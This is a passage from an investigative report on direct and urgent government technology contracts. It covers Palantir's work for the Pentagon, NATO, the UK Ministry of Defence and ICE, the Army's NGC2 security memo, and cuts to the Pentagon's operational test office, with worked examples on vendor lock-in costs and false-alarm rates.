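Two sources told Vincent that the Business Operators for National Defense programme had influenced the memo. The Pentagon launched it in February 2026 to bring private-sector executives into its purchasing, and aimed to recruit about 250 of them, according to Jamison. A defence official partly confirmed the link, telling Vincent that the memo reflected the department's wider work with the programme. Six days before the memo's date, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which she warned that such recruits might gain special access to decision-makers. According to her office, the department was offering finance and industry insiders up to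 $438,000 a year.

The official mainly defended the memo as "standard practice", saying the department routinely issues similar ones for many companies, but declined to give an example. When Vincent's article appeared on 13 August, the department had not said what it would buy or where the money would come from. The public learned of the instruction only because journalists saw a copy of the memo.

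Since 2024 agencies have committed $3.2 billion to Palantir, about half of it without competition, according to figures that Defense One took from the contract database GovTribe. The Congressional Research Service put the share awarded without competition at 35% for all federal contracts in fiscal 2025. The difference is not strong evidence of favouritism, because the two sources may count competition differently and Palantir does much of its business with the Pentagon, which often has only one possible supplier.

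### NATO's quick purchase and Britain's notice

In March 2025 NATO agreed to buy a version of the Maven Smart System for its military headquarters, at a price it did not announce. NATO said the purchase took six months from defining the requirement to acquiring the system, one of the fastest in its history. That is much faster than the Pentagon's typical competition for a large contract, but NATO was buying a product that the Americans had already spent years developing and testing. Six months would have been long enough to try the system against one or two rival products, but NATO's announcement did not mention such a trial.

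Britain's Ministry of Defence said more about its reasons, because the Procurement Act requires a notice before a direct award. Its notice, *UK5* (2025), published on 17 December, announced a three-year follow-on agreement with Palantir worth £240.6 million, starting in April 2026. The software supports "live operational decision making" and handles data at several levels of secrecy.

The ministry cited two grounds for a direct award, neither of which was urgency or the act's national security exemption. The first applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work. The second applies when the buyer already uses a supplier's services and changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The ministry said that its data systems use an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. To switch, it would have to rebuild that architecture,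 get new security approvals and retrain staff, which would disrupt military operations and planning.

The difficulties of changing supplier may be real, but the ministry's notice doesn't estimate what they would cost. Officials did estimate the cost of switching for the two Pentagon cloud orders that G2 Ops challenged. Without such an estimate, nobody outside the ministry can judge whether the difficulties are "disproportionate" to a £240.6 million contract.

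Under the notice, the ministry could sign from 30 December. Because of Christmas, only six full working days fell between the notice and that date, which left rivals little time to prepare a challenge. However, journalists and members of Parliament could see the contract's value and the reasons for the direct award before the contract began.

In early 2026 MPs questioned the lack of competition and Palantir's political connections. Peter Mandelson's lobbying firm had worked for the company, and in February 2025, while ambassador to the United States, he had joined the prime minister on a visit to its Washington office. Neither fact shows that he influenced the award. The ministry prepared or revised a conflicts assessment, according to the notice, but the only record of it there is the word "Yes" on a form. Parliament could have learned from a short published summary whose interests officials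 had checked.

### How lock-in works

Data is the first obstacle to leaving a platform like Palantir's. Suppose a navy keeps records on a ship's position, fuel, repairs and crew in four databases. The platform links them so that an officer who clicks on the ship sees everything together, and it applies rules about who may see what. If the navy leaves, it can probably export the records as ordinary tables. But the links and rules may exist only in the supplier's format, in which case a new company would have to rebuild them.

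As with the NHS platform, connected systems, trained staff and the tools those staff have built make it harder to switch suppliers. A feed from a radar or a supply depot, for example, needs its own software, and changing that software can require a new security approval. A ministry may also own its data but not the software that organises it or the models trained on it, and without rights to those it can't simply hire another company to maintain the same system.

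Allies' purchases can deepen a country's dependence on Palantir. The British ministry warned that leaving Palantir would mean losing the ability to work smoothly with the systems of NATO and other partners, and its notice refers to their "Palantir systems". NATO's quick purchase became part of Britain's case for staying with Palantir, and the same argument will be slightly stronger for the next ally that buys such software.

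Short contracts can hide the long-term savings from switching suppliers. In a hypothetical example, a ministry pays its current supplier £80 million a year. A rival would charge £60 million a year, but switching would cost a one-time £90 million.

| Invented example | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 years | £240 million | £270 million |
| Over 9 years | £720 million | £630 million |

The time the ministry needs to recover the cost of switching is

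switching cost ÷ yearly saving = £90 million ÷ £20 million = 4.5 years

An official who compares the options for one three-year contract will correctly decide to stay, and so will the officials who compare them for the next two contracts. But after nine years the ministry will have paid £90 million too much. The supplier can also work out roughly how much it can charge before switching becomes worthwhile.

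Longer contracts don't solve this, because they delay the next chance to switch. A ministry could instead require the supplier to prove every year that the ministry can export its data. It would pay another company to rebuild one small part of the system, such as spare parts for one type of vehicle, from exported data. The ministry could then measure the cost of switching instead of relying on assertions about it. The US rules against lock-in in civilian AI contracts do not cover national security systems such as Maven.

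The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir could still grow. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon might make Maven its main platform for command and control, which officers would use to direct attacks as well as identify targets. If Palantir became the "platform of platforms", the official said, "that would lock them in for a decade." In June the White House blamed earlier administrations for depending on single suppliers, but two months later Feinberg's memo committed the Pentagon to finding more money for Palantir.

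### Whether the product is simply better

Palantir's supporters explain its direct awards more simply, saying that soldiers prefer its software. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it". She also thought that it had grown so fast because it had very little structure, and that it would not have done so had it started as a program of record. If she is right, lighter rules helped the Pentagon develop something useful, much as Carril found that lighter procedures improved small American contracts.

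Voluntary use is evidence that a system is useful. Ukrainian units left many of their free Helsing drones in storage, whereas American commands kept asking for more access to Maven. But Stanley's office funds the main contract, so a command that likes Maven does not necessarily have to weigh it against other things it could buy. Maven's popularity can show that it is better than the older tools it replaced, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven is worth its price or better than a rival's new product.

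Palantir has also won in open competition. It went to court when the Army planned the next version of its battlefield intelligence system, and in 2016 a judge gave the company a second chance to bid, according to Fortune's *Palantir Emerges Victorious From Federal Court Over U.S. Army* (2016). Palantir then won a contract for the system against an established defence company, and MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence* put the possible value at more than $800 million over ten years. The award is the best public evidence for the product, because the Army had resisted Palantir and then chose it over a rival, but it is several years old and concerns a different system from Maven.

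A contract that starts with competition may not stay competitive. In July 2025 the Army placed an order worth up to $2.3 million under the contract for that intelligence system. HigherGov's *W56KGY25F0121* lists the order as full and open competition, but only one company bid.

Palantir still files bid protests when officials exclude it. In May 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was challenging the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had refused to consider commercial products for a new data analysis system. Palantir argued that this wasted public money and broke the law. The argument is good, and it applies equally to a smaller company that wants to compete for work Palantir already holds.

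A comparative exercise could settle more than any of this. The Pentagon could give two similar headquarters staffs the same simulated battle, one with Maven and one with a rival's system, then have them swap systems, because one staff may be better than the other. Observers from neither company would count correct and wrong targets and time each decision. Staff who already know Maven would have an advantage, so the rival's users would first need proper training.

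### A consultancy with a friend in the Pentagon

Feinberg's department also made a direct award to Alvarez & Marsal Federal, a consultancy. The award was not for AI, but it tested whether checks on conflicts of interest work when officials skip competition. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied*, reported in October that the consultancy had received a $281 million no-bid contract in June to advise George Kollitides's new Pentagon office. Kollitides had been a partner at an affiliate, the private equity firm Alvarez & Marsal Capital.

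A securities filing in April still listed Kollitides as a senior adviser to that firm, months after he started work at the Pentagon. He left the firm after the reporters began looking into his financial ties. The consultancy had already won a $67 million deal shortly after he joined the government. HigherGov's *W519TC269A010* lists a December 2025 agreement with the same consultancy for work on missile production, awarded through competition and worth up to $39.8 million. It may be an earlier version of the $67 million deal, in which case only the larger award was made without any competition.

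The Pentagon used other transaction agreements, which have lighter disclosure rules, for both deals that Davis and Faturechi examined. Experts told the reporters that using one for no-bid consulting was extraordinary.

Raw Story's *Trump’s billionaire Pentagon deputy defiant after he's confronted with corruption claims* (2026), summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported Feinberg's reply that the department had "a big shortage" of people with experience of running factories. Some officials told the Journal that the consultants partly duplicated existing work, since the Pentagon has its own team for raising arms production and thousands of staff inside contractors' plants. Feinberg could still be right about the shortage, because inspecting a factory and running one take different skills. But many consultancies advise manufacturers, and the department could have asked several for offers.

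A spokeswoman for the investment firm said its staff have no part in running the consultancy, and that the consultancy has no part in running the firm. If so, Kollitides may have gained nothing from the award. Whether he broke any rule depends on his financial interests, his part in the decision and whether he stepped aside.

Because the two companies are separate, a conflict form that covered only an official's own employer would not reveal a contract with that employer's affiliate, much as Britain's pandemic form did not show Ayanda Capital's links to the trade ministry. Here the evidence came partly from a securities filing meant for investors. A contracting officer could have searched for it before signing and asked Kollitides to end the relationship or stay out of the purchase.

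## Immigration enforcement software in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) cited urgency to justify buying Palantir's ImmigrationOS software in April 2025, although urgency has little to do with the company's military contracts. ICE detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which also runs Customs and Border Protection (CBP). President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border when he returned to office in January 2025, and DHS has since used that emergency to justify awarding contracts without competition.

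### What the urgency money bought

In the first half of fiscal 2026, DHS committed $16.9 billion under the urgency exception, which is meant for unusual cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was 92% of the $18.4 billion that all agencies committed under the exception. In all of fiscal 2025, DHS committed $585.5 million under it. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026), using preliminary data, put all DHS contract commitments in the same six months of fiscal 2026 at $30.1 billion. If both figures are right, DHS used the exception for more than half of its contract money in that period.

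Very little of the $16.9 billion can have gone to software. DHS awarded just over $1 billion in information technology contracts in about the first year of Trump's second term, according to TechSpot. Even if all of those contracts were urgent and fell within the same six months, they would make up about 6% of the total. ScheerPost (2026) described a narrower count, covering every kind of award, in which ICE and CBP contracts with 11 surveillance technology companies totaled $513 million for 2026, up from about $310 million in 2025.

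The border wall is a more likely explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, used powers from the emergency proclamation to waive dozens of environmental and contracting rules. The government had usually awarded fewer than ten wall contracts a year, but it awarded 52 in 2025. On 5 March 2026, DHS gave Barnard Construction a $960 million contract, according to Texas Signal's *The New “Smart” Border Wall Comes To Texas* (2026). Eighteen awards of that size would account for the whole urgency total.

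ICE's own share was small. New Lines' *The Questions Facing Kristi Noem and ICE* counted about $241 million in ICE urgency awards in the first year of Trump's second term, mostly for detention, compared with $149 million in the four years under President Biden. The government itself caused at least one of these emergencies. In October 2025 the administration abruptly stopped the Department of Veterans Affairs from processing medical claims for ICE detainees, which the department had done since 2002. ICE then declared "an absolute emergency" and gave two firms almost $89 million of work without normal bidding. The larger supplier started five months after the old service ended, which was enough time for ICE to have held a limited competition.

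The urgency total also excludes some software that ICE and DHS bought without competition. ICE added ImmigrationOS to an existing order, and the general competition rule doesn't cover such orders. A later agreement lets all of DHS buy Palantir's software. Its entry in the federal contract database, FPDS (2026), lists "Full and Open Competition" in one field and "Only One Source" in another. The Congressional Research Service used a third field to identify direct awards. That field is blank in this entry, so the Service's method would count the agreement as competed.

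### How ICE justified ImmigrationOS

ICE's notice *Investigative Case Management* (2025) lists three functions for ImmigrationOS. The software should help officers choose whom to arrest, giving priority to gang members, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas. It should also show in "near real-time" who has left the country voluntarily, and manage each case from identification to deportation. ICE wanted a prototype by 25 September 2025. It added the work to its order for Palantir's Investigative Case Management system, which agents use to record cases and search for links between people, phone numbers and addresses.

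The notice gives "Urgency" as the legal authority. ICE published it six days after the 11 April award, within the 30 days that agencies have for urgent awards. According to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, ICE argued that without the software it could not properly carry out the president's executive orders or pursue violent gangs such as MS-13 and Tren de Aragua.

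The dates weaken this argument. ICE named two executive orders, one from February 2017 and one from January 2025. The first was eight years old, so it can hardly have created a sudden need. The second was 81 days old when ICE made the award. After the Kentucky tornado, the Army Corps of Engineers estimated that the quickest limited competition would take at least 30 days, so ICE might have had time for one if it had started promptly. Officials do need time to turn a presidential order into a list of requirements, and the president wanted results quickly. But if a new policy is enough to establish urgency, an agency could use the exception for almost anything the president wants done soon.

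ICE chose Palantir because the company had worked with the agency for more than a decade, its software already drew on the necessary data, and the existing system had an authority to operate, which can take months to obtain. ICE claimed only that no other firm could build ImmigrationOS without unacceptable delay, not that no other firm could build it at all. Rivals were excluded by the combination of ICE's dependence on Palantir's existing system and the deadline. The authority to operate was an advantage, but it was not evidence that the new functions would identify the right people.

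The order had already grown well beyond its original value. ICE had raised it five times before ImmigrationOS, according to an April 2025 WIRED article republished by Wancore.

| Date | What ICE bought from Palantir | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Case management, original order | About $17 million |
| September 2023 | Largest of the five earlier increases | $19 million |
| April 2025 | ImmigrationOS prototype | About $30 million |
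| September 2025 | ImmigrationOS licences and support | About $30 million |
| June 2026 | Modernised case management | About $45.8 million |

ICE made the September 2025 award on the day the prototype was due, less than six months after the urgent purchase. This time it described Palantir, the system's maker, as the only company able to provide what it needed, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (2025). The work is due to run until September 2027, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*. Contracts under the urgency exception normally last no more than a year, but that limit probably doesn't apply to work added to an existing order.

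Neither DHS nor Palantir has said much more in public. DHS told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "looks holistically at technology and data solutions" that can meet its needs. A Palantir spokesperson did not answer questions about the company's growing role, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). An internal Palantir wiki page obtained by the news site 404 Media described the company as "a more mature partner for ICE".

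### A cancelled competition for visa screening

ICE also keeps the case records for a programme that checks visa applicants for security risks. In April 2026 it forecast a five-year contract to support the records system. According to HigherGov's copy of the forecast, the contract would be worth $5 million to $10 million, and ICE planned to award it in late September after a competition among small businesses. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* that ICE published a document on 7 October cancelling the competition and saying it would move the system to Foundry, the Palantir platform that the NHS also uses.

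*ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that the five-page document gives no cost or schedule for the move and does not explain why ICE chose Palantir. Under the document, the current supplier, Steampunk, receives $1.65 million to maintain the old system for up to two years while ICE looks into which of the department's contractors could carry out the move.

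That detail suggests the document mainly justifies keeping Steampunk. If so, ICE may not have been legally required to defend its choice of Foundry in it. But the choice of platform will probably determine far more than $1.65 million in spending, and rivals have no published reasoning to challenge. This also doesn't look like an emergency, because two years is plenty of time to compare Foundry with another product, even if ICE then decides Foundry is best.

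The case for Foundry is reasonable. ICE's investigators spent more than $150 million on their own analysis platform, RAVEn, but an inspector general reported in August 2026 that agents in six of the 11 field offices examined had largely stopped using it. Tang argues that moving to a platform that already works is sound engineering after such a failure. RAVEn's failure is also a reason to have the people who screen visas try Foundry before ICE commits to it.

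The records have known faults. The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2022) reviewed 120 applications that analysts had vetted. In 13, the analysts had not sufficiently supported their conclusions, and in another two, data transfer problems had left the case notes incomplete. DHS accepted the three recommendations, but all were still open in October 2026, according to Tang, who also found nothing in the new document about checking the records after the move. ICE could automatically compare every record before and after the transfer, but that would not fix poorly supported conclusions.

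### Assessments that came late or not at all

Federal law requires agencies to assess a new system's effects on privacy before they start using it. The relevant assessment for ImmigrationOS seems to be one from 2016, which covers the older case system. WIRED found it unclear what information ICE had added to that system in recent years. ICE does not appear to have published an accuracy test or an AI impact assessment for ImmigrationOS. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the legal group Just Futures Law was suing for records about ImmigrationOS in August 2026.

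A White House policy on the use of AI sets further conditions for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, and provide fail-safes and a means of appeal. Law enforcement uses are presumed to be high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular one is not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that DHS, in its January 2026 inventory, classed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that were presumed to be high-impact.

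One of the exempted uses is ELITE, another Palantir tool for ICE, which uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. ICE has used it since 7 June 2025. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the tool is not high-impact because it produces only tidied address data, which officers review before deciding what to do.

That may be accurate for the language model alone, but officers use the whole tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, citing internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reported that the tool maps possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. ICE uses it to find places where many such people may live. If the map helps determine which neighbourhood officers enter, the addresses strongly influence that decision. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, also thinks the inventory significantly understates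 what ELITE can do.

ICE could test the confidence score with people whose addresses it has already confirmed. Among addresses that score 70%, about 70% should be right. Suppose officers visit 40 addresses with that score:

expected wrong addresses = 40 × (1 − 0.7) = 12

If the software is overconfident and only half of those 40 addresses are right, officers will go to 20 wrong homes. An officer can't tell from the map whether 12 or 20 of them are wrong, so reviewing each result can't replace testing the software.

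ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints, in May 2025. DHS classed the app as high-impact, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created an appeal process. Mobile Fortify is not known to have been an urgent purchase, but it illustrates the risk of deploying security AI before safeguards are in place.

DHS was supposed to stop using any system that did not meet the conditions by 3 April 2026. It published an updated inventory only in July, with most of the missing safeguard entries filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But ICE reclassified a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted every entry about its safeguards. CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact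 and removed its earlier description of the app's safeguards. The deadline seems to have made DHS produce paperwork, but the inventory doesn't show whether anyone stopped using a non-compliant system between April and July.

### Who has challenged the urgent awards

GAO reviewed the department's urgency awards from fiscal 2016 to 2020, when annual spending on them rose from $75 million to $1.3 billion, largely because of the pandemic and hurricanes. In every case it examined, an unexpected event had justified skipping competition. But officials did not always update the justification when a contract later grew. A CBP order for temporary shelters increased by almost $20 million before officials drafted a new one. According to HSToday, the department's training centres let another contract grow from about $677,000 to $4.4 million without revising its justification. Officials remembered that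 someone had approved the increase but could not find a record of it.

Supervision was also weak. For six of 15 awards, CBP, ICE and the Secret Service could not produce the letter appointing someone to monitor the supplier, and in one case officials blamed the urgency. DHS accepted GAO's three recommendations. ICE avoided the main fault GAO had found by writing a new justification when it added ImmigrationOS to its existing order. But in six months of fiscal 2026, DHS committed 13 times as much money under the exception as in all of 2020, and someone must supervise each of those contracts.

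Congress has focused most on a $200 million advertising contract that did not involve AI. In February 2025 DHS cited the border emergency to limit competition for a campaign about immigration rules. Ouellette (2026), in *DHS Update*, explains that the department gave no notice before the award, although the rules seem to have required it, so rivals could not object in advance. Congressional hearings began in March 2026, and Trump dismissed Noem that month, partly over contracts of this kind.

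Courts can reject a claim of urgency, though none appears to have ruled on ImmigrationOS. Ouellette cites a 2021 case in which the Court of Federal Claims found that an agency should have prepared for losing an earlier protest instead of resorting to a direct award. In a 2006 case, the court objected that the winner of a supposedly urgent purchase seemed "preordained". A rival could have used both arguments against ICE, which based its deadline on an order nearly three months old and named Palantir as the only option.

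Advance notice has made some difference elsewhere by giving other firms a chance to object. In July 2026, ICE announced that it would directly award Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for a service to monitor up to a million people. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE withdrew the plan in August "in response to industry feedback". More than 50 companies had responded to ICE's first enquiry, but ICE had since changed the requirements. In September it received one offer, from Thomson Reuters, and accepted it without a second product to compare.

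### Errors and the people they affect

ICE wants the Thomson Reuters service to identify possible crime and fraud "before crime and fraud can materialize". Even accurate software would produce many false alarms, because few of the people it monitors are likely to be planning a crime. Suppose 1,000 of the million are, and the software flags 90% of them but only 1% of everyone else:

correct alarms = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

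false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of alarms that are correct = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

More than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent, even though a seller could truthfully say the software clears 99% of innocent people. When Wilkinson asked how the department would prevent misuse, a spokesperson declined to comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

An error in enforcement software can lead officers to go to the wrong home or detain the wrong person. Mobile Fortify misidentified one woman twice during a raid, according to Tech Policy Press, although ICE had described the app's results as "definitive". Detention can be dangerous, and New Lines reports that 31 people died in ICE custody in 2025, the most in two decades. For visa applicants, the likely harm is a wrongful refusal, which may separate a family or cause someone to lose a job.

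People flagged by immigration enforcement software cannot file a bid protest. Someone facing deportation can argue their case before an immigration judge, but the hearing only decides whether they may stay, and the judge may never learn that the lead came from software. Visa applicants have even less recourse, because American courts seldom review a consular officer's refusal.

People also can't contest a result they don't know about. Mackler describes a different DHS tool, which flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Applicants are not told, and officers need special permission to raise the software's findings in an interview. The department expanded the tool nationwide before approving the privacy assessment. Mackler proposes notifying people when AI contributes to a decision about them and giving them a chance to challenge it. For ELITE, the notice could simply state which address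 the software produced and where it came from, so that a lawyer could correct it before officers returned there.

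## The US Army's NGC2 network and the Pentagon's test office

ICE began using its face-matching app before it had finished the safeguards. The US Army also rushed Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that passes data between soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In September 2025, seven weeks after a large prototype award, an Army official warned that an enemy could get into the network and stay there undetected. The Army says it acted on the warning. But a security review can't show whether a system helps soldiers in battle, and the Pentagon had recently cut most of the staff who assess that.

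### A prototype for a whole division

In July 2025, DefenseScoop described NGC2 as a new design for how the Army communicates and reported that the Army planned to spend almost $3 billion on it in the next fiscal year. Soldiers use wireless tablets to reach planning tools, data and communication apps, according to The Defense Post. The network also carries AI models, but the faults that became public in 2025 were ordinary security faults, not AI errors.

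On 18 July 2025 the Army announced a $99.6 million other transaction agreement with a team led by Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft. The team had 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) presents the work as a continuation of earlier experiments, including a trial in California that March.

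The award apparently extended an existing agreement, and it is unclear whether the Army had opened the original to competition. The Army later hired a team led by Lockheed Martin to build a rival data layer, the software that combines information from different systems, for the 25th Infantry Division. It titled the announcement *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*, which suggests that it regarded Anduril's award as competitive too. NGC2 is therefore a case about speed rather than a clear example of a direct award.

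Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test just eight weeks after winning the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). The company also promoted a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions using NGC2, The Sunday Guardian reported. Even if all 26 went perfectly, the network could still fail about one time in nine, because a system with an 11% failure rate would get through 26 missions without a fault in about 5% of such exercises:

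(1 − 0.11)²⁶ ≈ 0.05

Successful firing is also little evidence that the network is secure.

### How software gets permission to run

Military software needs an authority to operate, and usually gets one through the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) lists among its cybersecurity rules. Officials first judge how much harm an enemy could do by reading or changing the system's data, or by shutting the system down. They then select protections to match, such as limits on who can open which files and a log of what each user does. The developer builds these in, and independent assessors test them. The programme lists the faults that remain and plans how to fix them.

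An authorizing official then reads the evidence and decides whether the military can accept the remaining risk. This official can take advice from staff but can't delegate the decision, so one identifiable person is accountable for it. Monitoring continues after approval because any update can introduce new faults.

The official can also give a limited or provisional approval.

| Decision | What it permits |
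|---|---|
| Full authority to operate | Normal use, usually for up to three years |
| Authority with conditions | Real use while the programme fixes listed faults by a deadline |
| Interim authority to test | A particular test on a live network or with real data, for a limited time, but no operational use |
| Continuous authority to operate | Frequent updates without a new decision each time, as long as monitoring continues |
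| Denial | No use |

An interim authority to test suits a prototype because testers need realistic conditions to find faults. But it protects soldiers only if commanders treat the system as an experiment. If a unit relies on the prototype for daily work, officials will find it hard to let the authority expire.

### The September memo

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, was the authorizing official for the NGC2 prototype. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, he wrote that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. He concluded that the Army should treat it as "very high risk", according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high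 risk'* (2025).

Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw which information, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure, according to Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, adds that several applications from outside suppliers had severe vulnerabilities.

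These faults make each other worse. An enemy who steals a soldier's login should see only what that soldier needs. Without access limits, one stolen login can open the whole network, and without logs nobody can tell what the thief read or changed. The danger also grows with the number of users. Suppose a division has 1,000 accounts and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a given month. The chance that an enemy gets at least one is

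1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Chiulli partly blamed haste, describing what seemed to be a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to ExecutiveGov. This is unusually direct evidence that speed had weakened a check, because Chiulli was the official responsible for judging the risk.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That could be true even if other suppliers' applications had faults, but it does not explain why the network as a whole lacked access limits and logs.

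The Army said it had mitigated the risks. Leonel Garciga, then its chief information officer, said staff had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle News. If so, the faults were much easier to fix in a prototype than they would have been in a network that the whole Army used.

Army officials have since described a more regular process. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), they said every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. Security teams also scan software continuously, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences alongside NGC2 tests over the past year. These checks address the faults Chiulli described, but the officials gave no comparable account of how many faults they still find.

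The authority-to-operate process worked as a safeguard because Chiulli was outside the office buying NGC2 and had a duty to judge its risk. He seems not to have suffered for his warning, since the U.S. Army now lists him as acting chief information officer. The public learned of it only because Breaking Defense, a trade news site, obtained the memo.

The warning did not slow the programme much. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, which covers far more than NGC2. On 22 June, days after the 11-month prototype period ended, the Army announced that it had chosen Anduril's Lattice software as the basis for NGC2's data layer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril lead NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin's work had at least given the Army a second data layer to compare with Anduril's.

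### What operational testing adds

Operational testing should find problems that even a secure network can have, such as delivering a message too late or showing a commander the wrong target. The programme and the service's testers first draw up a plan that sets out the missions, the threats and the data they will collect. For the most important systems, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve this plan. The service's test command then runs the trial with ordinary soldiers while DOT&E staff observe. DOT&E writes an independent report for Congress and the defence secretary on whether the system does its job, is reliable and usable, and can survive an attack.

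Testers could give NGC2 to a brigade for a week-long mock battle. Some testers would jam its radios and others would try to break into the network. Observers would time how long a target report took to reach a gun crew and count how often the software passed on a wrong report. They would repeat part of the battle with the Army's older system to see whether NGC2 was an improvement.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons the armed forces had tested badly, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress, so it does not depend on the service that wants to buy the weapon.

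### The order to cut the test office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), attributes the cuts to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. Hegseth also ended the contracts for support staff within seven days and put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

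Published figures for the office's staff before the cuts differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Senator Warren's office (2026) put the number of authorized civilian posts at 126, citing GAO's review of the cuts, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). But the posts listed by unit in that review add up to 89.

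| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All units | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit had almost recovered by January, but the land warfare unit still had only about a quarter of its posts. If each post cost $250,000 a year, cutting 59 would save about $15 million, which suggests that most of the planned savings had to come from elsewhere. Contractors had supplied much of the office's expertise and managed its test data, and staff lost access to that data for about two months.

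The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The cuts did not cause all of the fall. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, while DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025).

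Fast-tracked programmes were a problem for the test office even before the cuts. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which falls outside the office's formal mandate, skips many of the usual steps to demonstrate a prototype, or finish fielding a fairly mature product, within five years. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to examine more of these programmes, but by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

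GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed. This is weak reassurance, because the cuts were recent and an office with fewer testers is also less likely to discover such a case.

By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security, according to POGO, but the files themselves were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the address. POGO has published copies.

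### AI in the latest annual report

The most recent of those reports, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), has no chapter on AI and no entry for NGC2. The office may still be overseeing NGC2, because it doesn't write an entry for every system it oversees. It wrote that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis. It listed that expertise among its workforce needs and planned to study what expertise the recent cuts had removed. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods for testing AI are still emerging, which makes such expertise all the more important.

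In August 2025, the test office had too few staff to observe a security test of the Pentagon's office software. In 10 of 28 evaluations that year, it also lacked enough data from early fielding or early tests to judge a system fully.

Of the 11 systems the office could reach a verdict on, it found 4 (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The drop could easily be chance, since a result this low or lower would occur about one year in five even if the true rate were still 53%.

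Two programmes that left the oversight list in July 2025 are relevant to NGC2 and urgent AI purchases. One was the Army's older command-post software, which had finished its planned tests. DOT&E had published a classified report on how well that software resisted cyberattacks, so the software had received the kind of independent check NGC2 needs.

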